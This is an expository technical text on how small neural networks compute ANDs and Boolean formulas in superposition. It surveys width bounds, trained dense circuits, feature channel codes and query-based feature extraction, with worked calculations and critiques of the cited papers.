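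The amount of combining needed depends on the allowed error ε. The formula (v₁ + v₂)/2 − ¼ gives −0.25 when both bits are off, 0.25 when one is on and 0.75 when both are on, so it is always within ¼ of AND. A layer of m neurons that each copy one input would therefore achieve an error of ¼ for all pairs without any neuron combining inputs. No sum of separate responses to the two inputs can do better. Any such sum satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for AND the two sides differ by 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be ¼ or more. For any ε below ¼, each pair therefore needs at least one neuron with nonzero weights on both inputs.

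The naive solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1). It makes no errors, and every neuron has a short description, but it takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs.

A narrower layer can't be exact, but its errors can be very small. On the 4,950 inputs with exactly two bits on, the correct readouts form a 4,950 × 4,950 identity matrix, while 1,000 neurons and a constant can produce a matrix of rank at most 1,001. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared errors add up to at least 3,949. Spread evenly over the 24.5 million entries, that minimum is an error of about 0.013 each. The naive solution with 1,000 neurons would instead get 3,950 ANDs completely wrong.

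### Random groups of inputs

Hänni and colleagues spread the error in this way with a random construction. Each neuron connects to each input with probability p, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its activation is therefore the number of its connected inputs that are on, minus 1, or zero if none are on. One reads the AND of two inputs by averaging the activations of the neurons that connect to both.

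If both inputs are on, every neuron in this average outputs at least 1. Otherwise, each neuron outputs 0 unless other active inputs also connect to it. All errors are therefore positive, and they are small when few inputs are on.

For example, with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, a pair of inputs shares about ten neurons. Suppose exactly three inputs are on. If both inputs in the pair are on, the third active input adds 0.1 on average, so the readout is about 1.1. If only one is on, the other two active inputs raise the readout to about 0.2. If neither is on, the readout is about 0.03.

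Lowering p reduces these errors but leaves fewer neurons to average. At p = 0.05, a pair shares only 2.5 neurons on average, and about 400 of the 4,950 pairs share none. The construction sets p to (log m)²/√d, so that each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. For a fixed number of active inputs, the error is then at most about (log m)⁴/√d, and a width of about

(log m)⁸ / ε²

keeps it below ε. The number of pairs grows with the square of m and this width only with a power of its logarithm, so the saving is enormous for large enough m.

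However, "large enough" may mean very large. Shi and colleagues point out that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2. At ε = 0.1, the formula would give 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't predict this exact number, but it also doesn't guarantee a saving for networks of the size researchers train.

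### When the inputs already overlap

In a deep network, a layer usually receives its inputs in superposition, as d numbers that encode m features. Hänni and colleagues handle this by first reading each feature along its own direction. With nearly perpendicular directions, each readout is off by about 1/√d. A neuron that connects to about m/√d features adds up that many small errors. If their signs are random, the total is about

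√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives this exponent, but its theorem gives a width of √m, up to logarithmic factors, and the published proof sketch doesn't spell out the improvement. A corollary in the same paper goes further. For inputs with exactly s features on, it states that d neurons suffice for any number of features polynomial in d, with an error of about 1/√d.

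The corollary relies on a layer with random weights, which makes every AND readable without design or training. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution and the biases are zero. We can then read the AND of two inputs by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights on those inputs have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, adjusting for the size of each group.

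If only the first input is on, the sign of the weight on the second doesn't affect any activation, so the same-sign and opposite-sign groups have the same average and their difference is zero. If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other. With standard normal weights and no other active inputs, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group. Multiplying the difference by a fixed factor brings it to 1, the correct value of the AND.

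### Removing errors between layers

Larger Boolean circuits chain many ANDs together. A single layer can compute a shallow circuit, because the circuit's output can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of several inputs, and a neuron with a bias of −(n − 1) can compute the AND of n inputs. But a circuit with L layers can require ANDs of 2^L inputs, so the width of this solution grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

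A network needs fewer layers if it uses only one for each layer of the circuit, but then errors build up. If two inputs that should be 1 are both 0.9, ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) gives 0.8. The AND of two such outputs is 0.6, and one layer later the result is 0.2.

Hänni and colleagues give an example that provides a further reason to control the size of errors. It shows that the margin around a cutoff can be arbitrarily narrow, in which case a tiny error changes the answer. The features are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive" for points in a square. Hänni and colleagues also claim that the example shows that two features can each be separable by a cutoff although no ReLU layer makes their AND separable. It doesn't show this, because four ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are present.

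Their solution is an error-correction layer after each AND layer. It first reads all the features from the noisy activations. It then writes each feature to a new random set of neurons with weights of 1 or −1. Without noise, every neuron's total would be a whole number, so the layer can remove the noise by rounding. ReLUs can build the required staircase from steps of the form

3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

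This is 0 for x up to 1/3 and 1 for x from 2/3 up, so an input of 0.2 becomes exactly 0 and 0.9 becomes exactly 1. The full staircase has steps from −2 to 2.

Rounding can fail if the noise in a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share the neuron and push its total beyond 2 or −2. Such collisions are rare when few features are active, and the noise sets the tighter limit. Each neuron again adds up about m/√d errors of size 1/√d, so a layer of width d can clean up about d^1.5 features. A layer of 10,000 neurons could clean up roughly a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

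A network that alternates the two kinds of layers can emulate a circuit with m gates per layer, using two network layers for each circuit layer. A width of m^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors, is enough if at most s gates are on in any circuit layer. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof is only a sketch and that its supporting material is a draft.

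Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely affected the output. This is weak evidence that later layers in a real language model also correct small errors.

### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A layer can therefore store m′ features in superposition in about log m′ dimensions, if only a few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes exponentially more dimensions than storing them.

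The network's architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, with only the weights changing between lists. If the pairs are fixed and only their order varies, there are m′! possible orders. Each order needs different weights, because two networks with the same weights compute the same function. Specifying one of these m′! settings of the weights takes about log₂(m′!) bits, which grows like m′ log m′.

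For 4,950 ANDs, this is about 53,600 bits. With 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 6,700 weights, and a single square layer with that many has 82 neurons. In general, a network with a fixed number of n × n layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can store about n² bits, so it needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. A similar bound holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below half.

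Computing features requires a larger network than storing them because the weights have to encode which inputs go to which outputs. Random directions can store any set of features without information about how they will be used. The logic of AND isn't responsible for the difference, since Adler and Shavit obtain the same kind of bound for permutations, in which the network only has to move each input to a new position. Doubling the number of stored features adds a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number of computed features multiplies the required neurons by about 1.4.

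The bound applies to the whole family of lists, so it doesn't rule out a smaller network for one particular list. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, there is only one way to choose all the pairs, and the counting argument gives no minimum number of weights. This is one reason the construction of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the bound. Another is that their neuron count excludes the readouts, which contain information about which output is which.

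Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly matches their lower bound, using about √m′ log m′ neurons and m′(log m′)² weights. In their abstract, the logarithm is under the square root, which would match the bound exactly, but the body of the paper gives only the larger neuron count.

This construction gives many of the outputs their own set of neurons, whereas Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set and use the overlaps. Each input of an AND, when on, adds 1 to every neuron in that AND's set, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both inputs are on. These output channels work well when each input feeds few ANDs. Inputs that feed more than the fourth root of m′ ANDs need other methods, including reusable sets of neurons for each input. In the Universal-AND problem with 100 inputs, m′ is 4,950 and its fourth root is about 8. Every input feeds 99 ANDs, so all the inputs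 need these other methods.

The construction uses cutoffs to remove all errors, so it can be chained to any depth. It assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing up to v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v × 2^v × log m, which is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs.

| Task | Width, up to constant factors | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ | few active at once |
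| AND of all pairs, separate inputs | (log m)⁸/ε² | fixed number active |
| AND of all pairs, inputs in superposition | √m/ε², times logarithms | fixed number active |
| Deep circuit with m gates per layer | m^(2/3)s², times logarithms | at most s active per layer, nearly all inputs |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ log m′ | two active, fixed number of layers |

### The circuit that training finds

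These results don't show that training would find the constructions. Newgas tested this by training networks on the Universal-AND problem, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three inputs on. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so any superposition was in the hidden neurons. The readout was also trained and had about 10 million weights, so the network was short of neurons but not of parameters.

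With three inputs on, three of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. A network that always output zero would be right 99.9% of the time. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally, which made an error on a pair with both inputs on count 1,552 times as much as an error on a pair with neither.

Unlike the sparse construction, the trained network had a substantial weight from every input to every neuron. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about 75% of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. These weights nearly cancel on average, so other active inputs add noise to a neuron without consistently pushing it up or down.

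For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on the two:

| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% |

If p is the share of weights equal to 0.1, the classes have shares p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². The paper also gives p(1 − p) for class C, which appears to be a misprint because the shares would then add up to more than 1.

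With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the activations are:

| Class | Neither input on | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. When both inputs are on, for example, a class B1 neuron's total is 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the ReLU, A + C − B1 − B2 would be zero for every input, because A and C together contain the same weights as B1 and B2, so any nonzero value comes from the ReLU.

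In practice, other inputs are on too. When neither input of the pair is on, the three active inputs add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26 to each neuron's total, which is larger than any activation in the table. A single neuron is therefore too noisy to detect a particular AND, but the readout averages over hundreds of neurons, which reduces the noise.

The noise also doesn't bias the readout towards false positives. If v₂ is off, a neuron's weight on v₂ has no effect, so classes A and B1 have the same average activation, as do B2 and C. The readout then averages zero however many other inputs are on. Random layers work because of the same cancellation.

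### Why the trained circuit is dense

The following values compare the two circuits for 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. They are calculated for random weights, not measured in a trained network. The sparse circuit uses p = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the dense circuit uses the typical weights above. Each entry gives the average readout and its standard deviation.

| Inputs of the pair that are on | Sparse circuit | Dense circuit |
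|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.12 |
| One | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.06 |
| Both | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |

The dense circuit is noisier than the sparse one when neither input is on, but it distinguishes much more clearly between both inputs being on and only one being on. Each sparse readout averages about ten neurons, whereas each dense readout uses all 1,000.

Newgas makes a more general argument from the variance of the readouts. In the sparse construction, a neuron's noise has a variance proportional to sp, and about dp² neurons share each pair, so the variance of their average is proportional to s/(dp). Substituting p = (log m)²/√d gives

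s / (√d (log m)²)

In the dense circuit p is a constant, so the number of neurons in each class grows in proportion to d. But as s increases, the noise makes the four classes harder to tell apart, and the readout weights must grow with √s. The variance is therefore proportional to s²/d. This is lower than in the sparse construction as long as s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)².

The argument ignores constant factors and relies on approximations that Newgas doesn't prove, so it provides little evidence about exactly where the dense circuit stops being better. It also compares average errors, while Hänni and colleagues chose small values of p to guarantee a limit on the largest error.

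Training no longer produced the dense circuit when more inputs were on. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks, mainly those with no more neurons than inputs, output roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂) for each pair. A least-squares fit of a line through zero gives this coefficient when the three cases (neither input on, one on, or both on) count equally. These networks added separate responses to the two inputs instead of computing an interaction. In others, the first-layer weights stayed near their random starting values, and the networks relied on the readout. In a network with 100 neurons and 50 active inputs, the weights no longer clustered at two values and there were no class C neurons.

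Adding neurons, by contrast, didn't change the circuit. Newgas trained networks with up to 10,000 neurons, more than twice the 4,950 needed to give each AND its own neuron, and the weights stayed dense. The target requires some neuron to combine each pair of inputs, but no neuron has to combine all 100. A shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing either, because a network with 4,950 neurons could compute every AND exactly. The larger networks still learned a circuit that makes errors and averages them away.

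Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, may be part of the reason. Newgas used it in training and notes that it favors spreading a computation over many neurons. A rough calculation supports this. With 4,950 neurons and the typical weights above, the dense circuit's squared weights total about a third of the naive solution's, after rescaling both to minimize the totals. The experiments don't include networks trained without weight decay, so we don't know how much it matters. The random starting weights could also favor a dense circuit, since they already make every AND readable.

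### What can be interpreted

The best description of a single neuron in this network is a list of about 75 inputs that raise its activation and 25 that lower it. Knowing that the neuron is active gives almost no information about the AND of any particular pair of inputs.

The four classes have a short description, and the same rule works for every pair. The neurons are sorted by their weights on the two inputs, then the averages of A and C are added and those of B1 and B2 are subtracted. A person can understand this rule, though the list of which neurons belong to each class is long. The details of the list hardly matter, because another random assignment of the two weights would work about as well.

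These classes are harder to manipulate than the codewords in the network that computed 100 ReLUs, where each feature had five to seven neurons. Class A for one pair contains more than half of the layer. Silencing it should eliminate the response to that pair, but it would also remove 56% of every class for any pair that shares no input with it, and cut the response to those pairs by the same proportion. Changing one AND without affecting the others would require editing its readout weights.

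The same neurons also support functions the network was not trained to compute. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C gives XOR in the noise-free table, although its larger weights amplify noise more. Newgas froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and found a similar pattern of readout weights. Learning two clean values lowered the loss by only a constant factor.

Finding the AND of two features with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it. In the trained toy model, the readout uses the ANDs because training required it to. Hänni and colleagues warn that in a language model, even a direction that explains 80% of a concept's variance may not be used in the model's later computation.

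## Learning Boolean formulas

The networks in the previous section had a separate output for every pair of inputs. A Boolean formula joins several such conditions into a single yes/no answer, for example

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

In the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), each AND is a clause. No weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff can compute this formula, for the same reason as with XOR. The sum would have to be above the cutoff when only x₁ and x₂ are 1 and when only x₃ and x₄ are 1, but not when only x₁ and x₃ are 1 or when only x₂ and x₄ are 1. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. The hidden layer therefore has to combine inputs. Once it has computed the two ANDs, the network can compute the OR by adding them and applying a cutoff at ½.

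### Clauses as shared sets of neurons

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that trained networks compute such formulas by feature channel coding. The inputs of a clause all have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which is the clause's code. Each neuron in the set computes the AND on its own, for example as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Codes for different clauses can share some neurons, but not too many. Each code belongs to a combination of inputs, rather than to a single input as in the network that computed 100 ReLUs. One can look for a code by checking which inputs have weights of the same sign to the same neurons.

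In a constructed example with three neurons, the network adds the three activations and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.5.

| Inputs that are on | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1) | ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One from each clause | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂ and one other | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
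| x₃, x₄ and one other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A true clause always gives at least 2, and a mismatched pair gives 1. The left and middle neurons form the code for x₁ AND x₂, and the middle and right neurons form the code for x₃ AND x₄. The middle neuron is polysemantic. It responds equally to both clauses and to mismatched pairs, so its activation alone doesn't show whether the formula is true.

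The codes also predict the effect of silencing a neuron. Silencing the left neuron lowers the sum for x₁ and x₂ to 1, so the network misses that clause but still detects x₃ and x₄. Silencing the middle neuron lowers the sum to 1 for either clause alone, so the network outputs "true" only when all four inputs are on.

The example illustrates decoding but saves no neurons. The left and right neurons could compute the formula by themselves with a cutoff of ½.

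### Reading a formula from trained weights

Two of the three researchers had earlier designed codes of this kind by hand, in the construction that nearly matches their lower bound on width. To see whether training produces similar codes, the team trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output on an OR of eight ANDs, with the 16 inputs paired at random. A sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converted the output into a probability. Each of the 30,000 training examples had between two and six inputs on, and the formula was true for half of them.

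The raw weights looked like noise until Adler and colleagues put paired inputs next to each other and separated the neurons by the sign of their output weights. In every neuron with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a clause had nearly identical weights, and the bias was clearly negative. The researchers call these neurons positive witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is true. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ had six neurons, the code for x₅ AND x₁₂ five, and the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ four. Any two of these codes shared two or three neurons.

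Such overlaps produce false signals. For example, x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses but both have positive weights to neurons 0 and 4. When both inputs are on, those two neurons are active, whereas six are active when x₃ and x₁₁, which share a clause, are on. Neurons with negative output weights, called negative witnesses, help cancel the false signal. In these neurons, the two inputs of a clause tend to have weights of opposite sign. A neuron with weights of 1 on x₃ and −1 on x₁₁ is active when x₃ is on without x₁₁ and inactive when both are on. Together, the negative witnesses roughly compute the XOR of each pair.

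A simple procedure recovers the formula from the first layer's weights. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, then matches each input with the input whose weights correlate most closely with its own. Taking absolute values helps because partners have similar weights in positive witnesses and opposite weights in negative witnesses, so their absolute values are similar in both. Adler and colleagues tested the procedure on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. It found nearly all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to reach a low error on new inputs.

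The procedure relies on knowing the form of the formula. It assumes that every input has exactly one partner, and correlation alone doesn't show that an AND joins the two. The signs and biases can show this, or the experimenter must already know it.

The network had twice as many neurons as clauses, so it could have given each clause its own neuron. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training doesn't find this solution because there are many more solutions with overlapping codes. There are about 500 million ways to assign eight clauses to separate neurons out of 16. If each clause can instead use any five neurons, there are about 10²⁹ assignments, although not all of them would work. However, the number of solutions of each kind doesn't determine how often training finds them. The result agrees with evidence from copying tasks that neurons can remain mixed even when there are enough of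 them.

### Adding clauses at a fixed width

Adler and colleagues made the target harder without changing the network by adding clauses to the formula. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four randomly chosen inputs. Half of the training examples satisfied a clause, and the other half were near misses in which three of a clause's four inputs were on. The researchers averaged the results over ten formulas for each setting.

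At all three widths, the training error began to rise when there were roughly as many clauses as neurons. To find out why, the researchers looked at the signs of each clause's four weights in each neuron. A code neuron for a clause is a positive witness whose four weights for that clause are all positive. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 code neurons, whereas random signs would give about two. The number of code neurons per clause fell as the researchers added clauses, and errors began to accumulate when it dropped below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.

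The decline follows from a rough count. In a network with N neurons and m inputs, about half of the neurons are positive witnesses, and about half of the weights in each are positive. The negative weights are needed because a neuron with only positive weights couldn't distinguish four inputs from one clause from four inputs from different clauses. This leaves Nm/4 positive weights. If each code neuron uses four of them, the average number of code neurons per clause is at most

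Nm / 16k

where k is the number of clauses. With 32 inputs this equals 2N/k, which is 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons. The trained networks came close to this value. If the estimate is right, errors begin at that point only because there were 32 inputs, and with 64 inputs the network could have handled about twice as many clauses.

However, the estimate isn't a strict limit, because it counts each positive weight for only one clause. With 64 clauses on 32 inputs, each input belongs to eight clauses on average, so one weight can contribute to several codes. The estimate for 64 clauses is N/32 code neurons per clause, the same as random signs would give. Adler and colleagues measured slightly more than this and attribute the difference to overlap between clauses. They also report that networks can handle far more two-input clauses, which overlap more.

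Some of Adler and colleagues' results suggest that networks seem to get gradually worse as full codes run out, with partial codes helping, although the researchers conclude that the network has no "Plan B" when codes no longer fit. With 16 neurons and 64 clauses, the estimate is half a code neuron per clause, so many clauses probably had none. The training error still stayed below 15%, compared with 50% for guessing. As the weights filled up, neurons with three positive weights and one negative weight on a clause also became slightly more common than chance, and the researchers interpret these as approximate codes.

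### More neurons, but no more weights

A network may have too few code neurons because it has too few neurons or because it has too few weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They used formulas in which each input appears in exactly one clause. A network with eight neurons, trained on eight clauses of four inputs, reached 78.7% accuracy on new examples and had clear codes for only four of the clauses. By the estimate above, the network had room for two code neurons per clause, so room alone doesn't guarantee that training finds a code.

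The researchers then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves. They kept the total number of nonzero weights the same by removing the smallest ones, and continued training. When they kept the inputs of each clause together, accuracy rose to 99.4% and all eight clauses had clear codes. This split requires knowing the formula in advance, but even a random split raised accuracy to 88.7%.

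Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer collisions. A collision occurs when one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses, eight in total. After a random split, each half keeps any given input with a probability of about ½, and so keeps all eight with a probability of about 1/256. Because the split also doubles the number of neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

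Their analysis also predicts that most clauses will still have a neuron that keeps all four of their inputs, but eight neurons are too few for this. Splitting a neuron's 32 inputs into random halves of 16 keeps a given clause together about 10% of the time, so about 43% of clauses would not stay together in any of the eight neurons. Accuracy rose anyway, which is further evidence that partial codes are useful.

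Splitting helped most when the original network had few neurons relative to the number of clauses. For networks with eight neurons, the benefit leveled off beyond about 16 clauses.

### When the codes appear

Adler and colleagues also tracked the signs of the weights while a network with 32 neurons learned a formula with four clauses. Code neurons became more common before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Their number stopped growing after the second, when the reported error was still about 55%, no better than guessing.

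Later, many of the negative witnesses shifted from two positive and two negative weights on a clause to one positive and three negative. For example, a neuron with weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1 has a total of 0 when all four inputs are on, so it doesn't activate. If one of the inputs with a negative weight is off, the total is 1 and the neuron activates, indicating that the clause is incomplete. It doesn't activate if the input with the positive weight is off, so other neurons have to detect that case.

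After the second epoch, one could have read the right formula from the positive witnesses alone, but the network couldn't yet compute it. Finding a code therefore doesn't show that the network's output is correct. The output also depends on the negative witnesses and on the sizes of the weights, which a description based on signs leaves out.

### How complete are the explanations?

Adler and colleagues say they provide complete mechanistic interpretations of several small networks that learn either formulas without negation or a task modeled on vision, in which the network has to detect four active inputs in a row. For the formulas made of pairs, the claim is reasonable if a complete interpretation means recovering the target. It is weaker if the interpretation also has to predict the network's mistakes, because the recovered formula gives the correct output for every input.

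The target in the vision task is an OR of AND clauses over inputs such as x₁ to x₄, x₂ to x₅ and x₃ to x₆, so neighboring clauses share three of their four inputs. A decoder that used only the extracted codes gave exactly the right answer 82.63% of the time, while the network's error rates were 0.71% and 1.65%. The codes therefore capture much of the computation but omit some information that the network uses.

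Negation makes the signs harder to interpret. To compute x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄, a neuron can use ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 2), which has three positive weights and one negative weight. Adler and colleagues found codes in networks trained on clauses with one negated input. But in crowded networks, the same signs also occur as an approximate code for a clause without negation. This causes confusion only when the formula is unknown, because signs alone can't always distinguish the two.

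The codes can also describe a different formula from the one that the experimenter wrote down. For an AND of ORs, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), the trained networks had codes for the ways the formula can be false:

NOT [(NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄)]

The two versions are logically equivalent by De Morgan's laws. An analyst looking for a neuron or code for "x₁ OR x₂" could conclude that the network has no readable structure.

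Adler and colleagues mostly propose, rather than test, a way to extend their method to deeper networks. The method works on the first layer because each column of the weight matrix corresponds to a known input. In later layers, each column corresponds to a neuron that may be part of many codes. They propose factoring each layer's weight matrix W as W = CD, where D decodes the previous layer's codes into separate features and C encodes those features into new codes. This factorization isn't unique, because replacing C and D with CA and A⁻¹D, for any invertible matrix A, leaves W unchanged. Identifying the meaningful version requires other information, such as the codes already found in the previous layer. They tested only slight extensions of the basic case, for example adding an embedding layer before the hidden layer.

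The method is also static by design, using only the weights. Shi and colleagues require claims near the top of their scale to be tested by intervening on a feature and measuring how the behavior changes. A natural test would be to silence the neurons in one clause's code and check whether the effects on all the clauses match the overlaps between their codes. The evidence from the trained networks is mostly correlational but fairly strong, because code neurons are much more common than chance would predict and errors rise as these neurons run out.

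### Recovering features by asking questions

Another approach doesn't look at the weights at all. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that an algorithm can recover features from a function's outputs alone, if the function has the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂(v₂ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and each response σᵢ depends only on how far the input lies along that direction. There may be more directions than input dimensions. The algorithm chooses inputs and receives the corresponding outputs. The result relies on several assumptions:

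- Each response is zero at zero and can't change faster than a fixed rate.
- No two directions are nearly parallel, including nearly opposite ones.
- The algorithm can query any real-valued input, and the answers are nearly exact.

The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, the dimension and the desired accuracy. The algorithm reconstructs the function on a bounded region and finds, up to sign, every direction whose response isn't nearly linear there. It can't identify directions with linear responses, since x₁ + x₂ could come from one feature along (1, 1) or from two features, one for each input.

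The method uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves. A response to a single direction contains only waves that run along that direction, so the waves that make up the whole function lie on n lines through the origin in the space of possible waves. The algorithm searches for these lines one coordinate at a time. It estimates the total strength of the waves in a thin slice by averaging products of function values at pairs of points, and it discards slices where the total is close to zero. Fixing two coordinates in a random coordinate system leaves at most one possible line away from the origin, which keeps the number of candidates manageable.

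A network with one hidden layer has the required form before its final sigmoid or cutoff, apart from a constant that is easy to subtract. A sigmoid can be inverted if the probabilities are precise enough. For the three-neuron network, the algorithm would find (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), rescaled to length 1, which are the input directions of the neurons rather than the clauses. In Liu's terms the middle neuron is a single feature, although it mixes two clauses. The algorithm could therefore replace access to the first layer's weights, but an analyst would still have to decode the clauses by looking for codes across the recovered directions.

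Whether the theorem covers a Boolean formula depends on how the formula behaves between 0 and 1, because its values on bits alone don't determine the directions. For example, the two formulas for XOR in the earlier section, a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), agree on all four bit inputs but use different directions. A query at (½, ½) distinguishes them, because the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If a formula is defined only for bits, no such query is possible.

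A system that returns only "true" or "false" is also outside the theorem, because its output jumps at the cutoff and so changes faster than any fixed rate. Smoothing the output doesn't always help. For the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), the sum

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

satisfies the assumptions, but it equals 2 when both clauses are true. Capping it at 1 gives exactly the right value for all bits. However, the cap is a further nonlinear step applied to the combined result, and the capped function is no longer a sum of single-direction responses. In such a sum, each bend extends along an entire hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. The capped function bends where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 3, but only in the region where x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄ are both greater than 1. Networks with several hidden layers generally have bends that stop partway like this, so Liu's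 guarantee doesn't cover them.

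## Learning several functions of the same input

In the experiments described so far, the outputs of any one network were about equally hard to compute. A network can also learn several quite different functions of the same input. Researchers have varied how hard these functions are and how many a network has to learn, and found that both affect how the functions share the hidden layers, even when there are plenty of neurons.

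### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output two features of a list of random bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard feature is the parity of four others. The remaining bits are irrelevant. The list is 32 bits long according to the main text and 64 according to the appendix. In the main experiments, four inputs carried copies of the easy bit, so that both features involved the same number of inputs. The results were similar but slightly weaker with a single copy.

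Each network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons. The researchers trained ten networks until each computed both features correctly on new examples, then examined the last hidden layer. From that layer on, each output is only a weighted sum with a cutoff, so the two features play the same role in the rest of the computation.

To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature. A probe does the reverse and would have succeeded for both features. For a feature that is on half the time, let d be the average activations when it is on minus the average when it is off. The share of the variance in the activations that the feature explains is then

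R² = |d|² / (4 × total variance)

*Representation biases*, the 2025 follow-up, gives an example in which the easy feature explains more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. The variance a feature explains depends on the square of the distance it moves the activations, so the easy feature moves them about √10, or 3.2, times as far as the hard one.

Most of the 64 neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one. The target doesn't require this mixing, because the two features depend on separate bits and the network has plenty of neurons for two outputs.

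The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately. A linear probe could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Yet the share of variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. The same happened in networks trained on four features of varying difficulty, where adding hard features increased the variance explained by the easier ones, and adding easy features reduced the variance explained by the rest.

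### Training order and frequency

As the first section explained, both training on the hard feature first and counting all activity that depends on its four bits are needed to close the gap. With both, the hard feature is slightly ahead in some cases.

However, this method favors the hard feature because the regression can use a different average for each of the 16 possible patterns of four bits. It therefore also counts activity that merely copies one of the bits. In untrained networks, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did, so a high value doesn't show that the network uses this activity to compute parity.

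A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind on in half the examples and the other in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, although the networks learned all four perfectly.

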